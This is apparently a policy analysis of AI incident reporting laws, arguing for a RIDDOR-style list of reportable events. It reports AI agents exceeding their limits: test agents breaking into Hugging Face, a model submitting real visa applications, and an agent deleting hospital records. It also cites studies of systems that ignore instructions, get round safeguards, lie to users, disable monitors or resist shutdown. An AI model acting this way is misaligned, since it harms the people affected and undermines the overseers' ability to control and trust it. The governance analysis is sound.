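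In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply these conditions to the Hugging Face attack. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company, so that exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The increase in catastrophic risk is hardest to establish. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the theft of some test answers falls far short of that. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

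They object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. A phrase like "materially increased" also gives developers the same excuse not to report as RIDDOR's diving qualifier.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses the same definition as California in SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. Developers therefore have one definition to work with instead of three, but all three laws have the same gaps.

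The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### An AI agent deletes a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for administrative work, and the agent deletes the patient records. The IT staff restore everything from a backup before any patient is affected. The table shows how each set of rules would treat this, assuming the rules apply where the hospital is and Article 73 is fully in effect.

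| Rules | Must anyone report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RIDDOR | No | Schedule 2 has no entry for lost records |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not if the staff restore the records quickly | Lost patient data counts as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | No | There was no serious harm, but a developer that signed the code should take account of the near miss |
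| NIS2 | Possibly, by the hospital | The deletion may have been capable of causing severe operational disruption |
| Data protection law in the EU and UK | Possibly, by the hospital | Losing personal data can be a breach, but a low risk to patients may remove the duty to notify |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
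| OECD definitions | No | The event looks like an AI hazard, and the definitions carry no duty to report |

Whether Article 73 requires a report depends on timing. If the agent counts as high-risk and the records as part of critical infrastructure, the two-day deadline applies. The European Commission says that a provider should send an initial report if it is still unclear by then whether the damage is irreversible. A hospital that takes three days to check its backup could therefore trigger a report, while one that finishes by the next morning would not. Although the agent did the same thing in both cases, the report would depend on the quality of the hospital's backup.

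The two laws most likely to require a report put the duty on the hospital. HSF Kramer confirms that the data protection rules are the same whether or not a human caused the breach. But these laws are mainly about whether the hospital could keep running and whether its patients' data was safe. The agent's developer is best placed to find out why the agent deleted the records and whether it might do so at another hospital, but would probably not have to tell any regulator.

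## Could a RIDDOR-style list work for AI?

Nobody in the British government with responsibility for AI would necessarily hear about the hospital's deleted records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, pointed out this kind of gap in 2024, when Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that the government should learn about new AI harms from incident reports and not from the news. The paper made three recommendations to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology:

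1. set up a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services
2. ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are
3. build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database

None of these steps would have required a private company to report anything. The paper's summary compares AI with aviation and medicine. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* says the proposed central hub would resemble the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Shaffer Shane wanted early warning of larger harms, but the summary does not mention RIDDOR or near misses.

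CLTR went further in September 2025, calling for a UK AI bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents to the government (Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The bill would also let ministers demand information from the companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. The reports were meant to speed up the response to an emergency, whereas a list of dangerous occurrences is meant to catch problems before an emergency happens.

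### Do harmless precursors happen?

CLTR's work provides some evidence that they do. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots of AI systems at work or links to chatbot conversations. They looked for systems that pursued goals their users had not intended, or that hid what they were doing. They scored each case out of nine for the strength of the evidence, kept those with five or more, and removed duplicates. They counted 698 incidents from more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

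The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. More people using AI agents might explain much of the rest.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found systems that ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards and lied to users, but no catastrophes. Many of the 698 incidents caused some harm, such as the loss of important files, so not all were near misses. But the harm was minor compared with what the same behaviour could do at a power station.

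CLTR now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the government's AI Security Institute. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The total for the year had passed 1,600 by the end of August.

These figures can't give a rate. Eastern Eye (2026) explains that an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X, and most of those who do are software developers. The Observatory therefore thinks it is undercounting, though faked screenshots could also inflate the count. The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents themselves, which would be a much better source than social media.

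### The government's position

On 12 October 2026 the government said it would look at how serious AI incidents and near misses can be identified and reported. Its announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), links this work to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules that protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

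So Britain has committed to looking at near misses but imposes no general duty to report them. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, warns that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

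The choice of bill may matter, because rules designed around essential services could well cover the deletion of a hospital's records but would less obviously cover a developer whose model escapes during a test.

### Why name the events in advance?

A company that must report "serious" incidents has to judge how serious its own incident was, whereas with a list it only has to recognise what happened. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, and European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covered it. If the law had listed "a model under test breaks into an outside computer system", there would have been little doubt that the break-in had to be reported.

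The developer may also be unable to see the harm. For example, it might detect that someone has copied a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that a report should not wait for harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The paper would escalate the theft of weights, a developer's loss of control, and a model's assistance with weapons of mass destruction, whether or not harm has followed.

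Vague reporting duties are also easier to evade. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety. It describes car manufacturers who exploited unclear rules on reporting defects by denying that the faults were related to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault. Clear rules can also be evaded if they contain a loophole. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

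The review also includes a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The ratio may be different for AI, but a law that required reports only of actual harm would probably leave the regulator without most of the useful evidence.

Wei and Heim treat lists as one option, alongside thresholds based on outcomes, system behaviour or broken procedures, and say it is unclear which would suit AI best.

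### Three sample entries

The entries below are illustrations of how a list might read. They are not anyone's official proposal.

| Type | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Bare event | An AI model under test gains access to a computer system that the test did not authorise it to use |
| Measurable threshold | An AI agent deletes or alters the records of more than 1,000 people in a live system without an instruction to do so, even if staff later restore them |
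| Failed safeguard | A developer's command to shut down a frontier model fails to stop it, or the model disables a monitor that the developer relies on to detect dangerous behaviour |

A developer can detect unauthorised access from records of network traffic, if it keeps those records and someone checks them. OpenAI missed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have a reason to check if the rules allowed ignorance as a defence only as narrowly as RIDDOR does.

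A recent case shows where the list's wording would need work. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

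This is the kind of harmless event a list should catch. But if the test gave the model general access to the web, a lawyer could argue that the website was an authorised system. The entry would need to define anything outside the test plan as unauthorised. It would also need to specify whether Anthropic had to file one report or 20.

The number of reports could be large. Parekh (2026), relaying a story by the news site Axios in the newsletter *AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. It is unclear how many involved an outside system.

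When an AI agent deletes records, the organisation using it will usually notice before the developer does, so that organisation should have the duty to report. A hospital, for example, would have to report the deletion even if it restored every record by the next morning, and nobody would need to decide whether the damage was irreversible.

The figure of 1,000 people is arbitrary, but it would exclude most cases of a programmer losing a folder of files. A regulator could start with a high threshold and lower it after seeing how many reports came in. Like RIDDOR's 24-hour rule for fires, the threshold measures danger only indirectly. Losing ten records in an intensive care unit could be much worse than losing 1,000 addresses from a mailing list.

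**Failed controls.** This entry resembles RIDDOR's rule on radiography sources that fail to return to their shield. Whoever sends a shutdown command can tell whether it worked. A disabled monitor is harder to spot because it may not record its own failure, so the developer would need a separate log that the model cannot alter.

This entry would probably produce fewer reports than the other two, as long as it excluded tests of whether a model will resist shutdown. RIDDOR has a similar exception for training with escape apparatus at mines. The entry also excludes cases where users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which happen far too often for individual reports to be of much use.

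### Do we know enough to write a list?

People can report an incident without understanding its cause, so it matters less that engineers understand crane failures much better than anyone understands AI failures. A site manager can report an overturned crane without knowing what made it fall, and a developer could likewise report a model in the wrong computer system without being able to explain its behaviour.

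RIDDOR's drafters knew from long experience which events tend to come before deaths. Nobody has that experience with AI catastrophes. Anyone drafting an AI list would have to guess which harmless events tend to come before a catastrophe, and the list might produce thousands of reports about the wrong ones.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten incidents, and the results illustrate how hard it is to get the criteria right. The framework correctly raised an alert about an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where little harm had occurred but much more was possible. But it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had classed as a near miss.

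Gomez and colleagues also identify harms that no list of events can catch. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem does not occur at a particular moment, so they suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of the harm, as banks do with losses from fraud. A RIDDOR-style list would need similar monitoring alongside it.

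Lists also go out of date. The proposal to add tunnels to RIDDOR's list took 13 years, which would be too slow for AI because it changes faster than tunnelling. General wording helps. "Any lifting equipment" has aged better than a list of machines, and "gains access to a computer system" should outlast any particular type of model. Parliament could also let a regulator amend the list each year without a new law, but companies would then have to keep up with the changes, and most small British firms made no effort to learn about RIDDOR's 2013 changes. The few frontier developers, which have legal departments, should manage better, but the hospitals and banks that use their models may not.

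### Too many reports, and too little information

Tens of thousands of episodes is a lot for two companies to examine, given that all employers in Great Britain together sent fewer than 95,000 RIDDOR reports in a year. Monitoring software can raise alerts much faster than site managers can fill in forms. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have to check these alerts, and that this burden may grow as AI systems and their monitors multiply.

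A regulator could reduce the number of reports by requiring only one for each group of events with the same cause. EU rules already make financial firms report related computer failures together. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 20 visa applications would be one report with a count. However, a company might group unrelated events to make its record look better.

Automatic monitoring would not catch everything, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A duty that covered only automatic alerts would not cover such incidents.

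The information is also spread across several organisations. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting where 36 experts discussed this problem. The developer, who understands the model, may never see what it does in a customer's business. The customer sees the effects without knowing the cause, and confidentiality clauses often stop them from sharing data.

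RIDDOR deals with divided responsibility by naming one responsible person for each type of event. An AI list could do the same, with developers reporting escapes from tests and users of AI agents reporting deleted records. Reports could still go to a single address. Wei and Heim describe a centre run by the US Coast Guard that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other incidents, then passes each to the right agency.

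Open models are a harder case because anyone can download and run them without a developer watching. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that covers them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. People who release such a worm on purpose will not report it, so the first report would have to come from a victim or a researcher.

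### Would companies be honest?

Wei and Heim sort the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions. The table applies them to RIDDOR and to an AI list.

| Dimension | RIDDOR | Issue for an AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning and enforcement | Fear of enforcement may discourage reports |
| Who reports to whom | Responsible person to safety regulator | Developers and users see different events |
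| Type of incident | Safety | Many AI events are also security breaches |
| Level of risk | Injuries and listed harmless events | Nobody yet knows which harmless events matter most |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Britain has no equivalent AI duty |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows which firm is reporting | Employees may need a confidential route |
| What happens next | HSE may investigate and need not publish | Some details could help attackers |

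The policy goal is the main difficulty. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the two need opposite designs. People report more openly when they expect no punishment, but a regulator needs to know who was responsible. RIDDOR attempts both, and employers report only about half of the injuries they should. Fear of prosecution may be part of the reason, but ignorance of the rules could also explain much of it.

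American aviation separates the two goals. NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US rail regulator copied the idea and also had NASA run its system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

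An AI law could make it an offence to hide a listed event while promising that the report itself would not be grounds for a penalty. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has technical expertise and is not a regulator, so it might collect the reports, as NASA does for US aviation. This arrangement would not suit every case, because the public would reasonably expect someone to intervene if a company reported the same failed safeguard five times and did nothing about it.

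Secrecy is an easier problem. A report explaining how a model got past a security control could help someone else do the same, but RIDDOR does not oblige HSE to publish individual reports, and an AI regulator need not be obliged to either. The regulator could warn other developers privately, then publish totals and lessons once those developers had fixed the weakness. It would have to protect the reports well, because people would have reason to steal them.

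### Two other designs

Several proposals, including one from The Future Society, would require reports of serious harm and leave near misses to voluntary channels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposed a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, with a separate channel for the public and an independent body to investigate major incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar American idea.

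Voluntary reporting can cover people whom a legal duty would miss, and it doesn't require anyone to define every near miss in advance. It also matches near-miss systems in other industries, which tend to be voluntary. But it depends on goodwill, and CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they may behave more like the railways than the airlines. Under this design, Anthropic would still have reported its visa applications, but a company that didn't want to report could legally have stayed silent.

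The other model comes from public health. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, however few cases there are. Gomez and colleagues based their triggers for reporting before harm occurs on this "always notify" list. A general clause also requires countries to assess other unusual events and report any that may amount to an international emergency.

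For AI, the short list might contain the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model's escape into outside systems and a failed shutdown. The general clause would cover dangerous events that the drafters had not foreseen, as RIDDOR's had not foreseen the flooded tunnel. But it would also require companies to judge what to report, which a list is supposed to avoid, and they could use that discretion as diving contractors have used "significant risk". The clause would therefore work better as a backstop, with regulators adding the most important events to the list as soon as they learn to recognise them.
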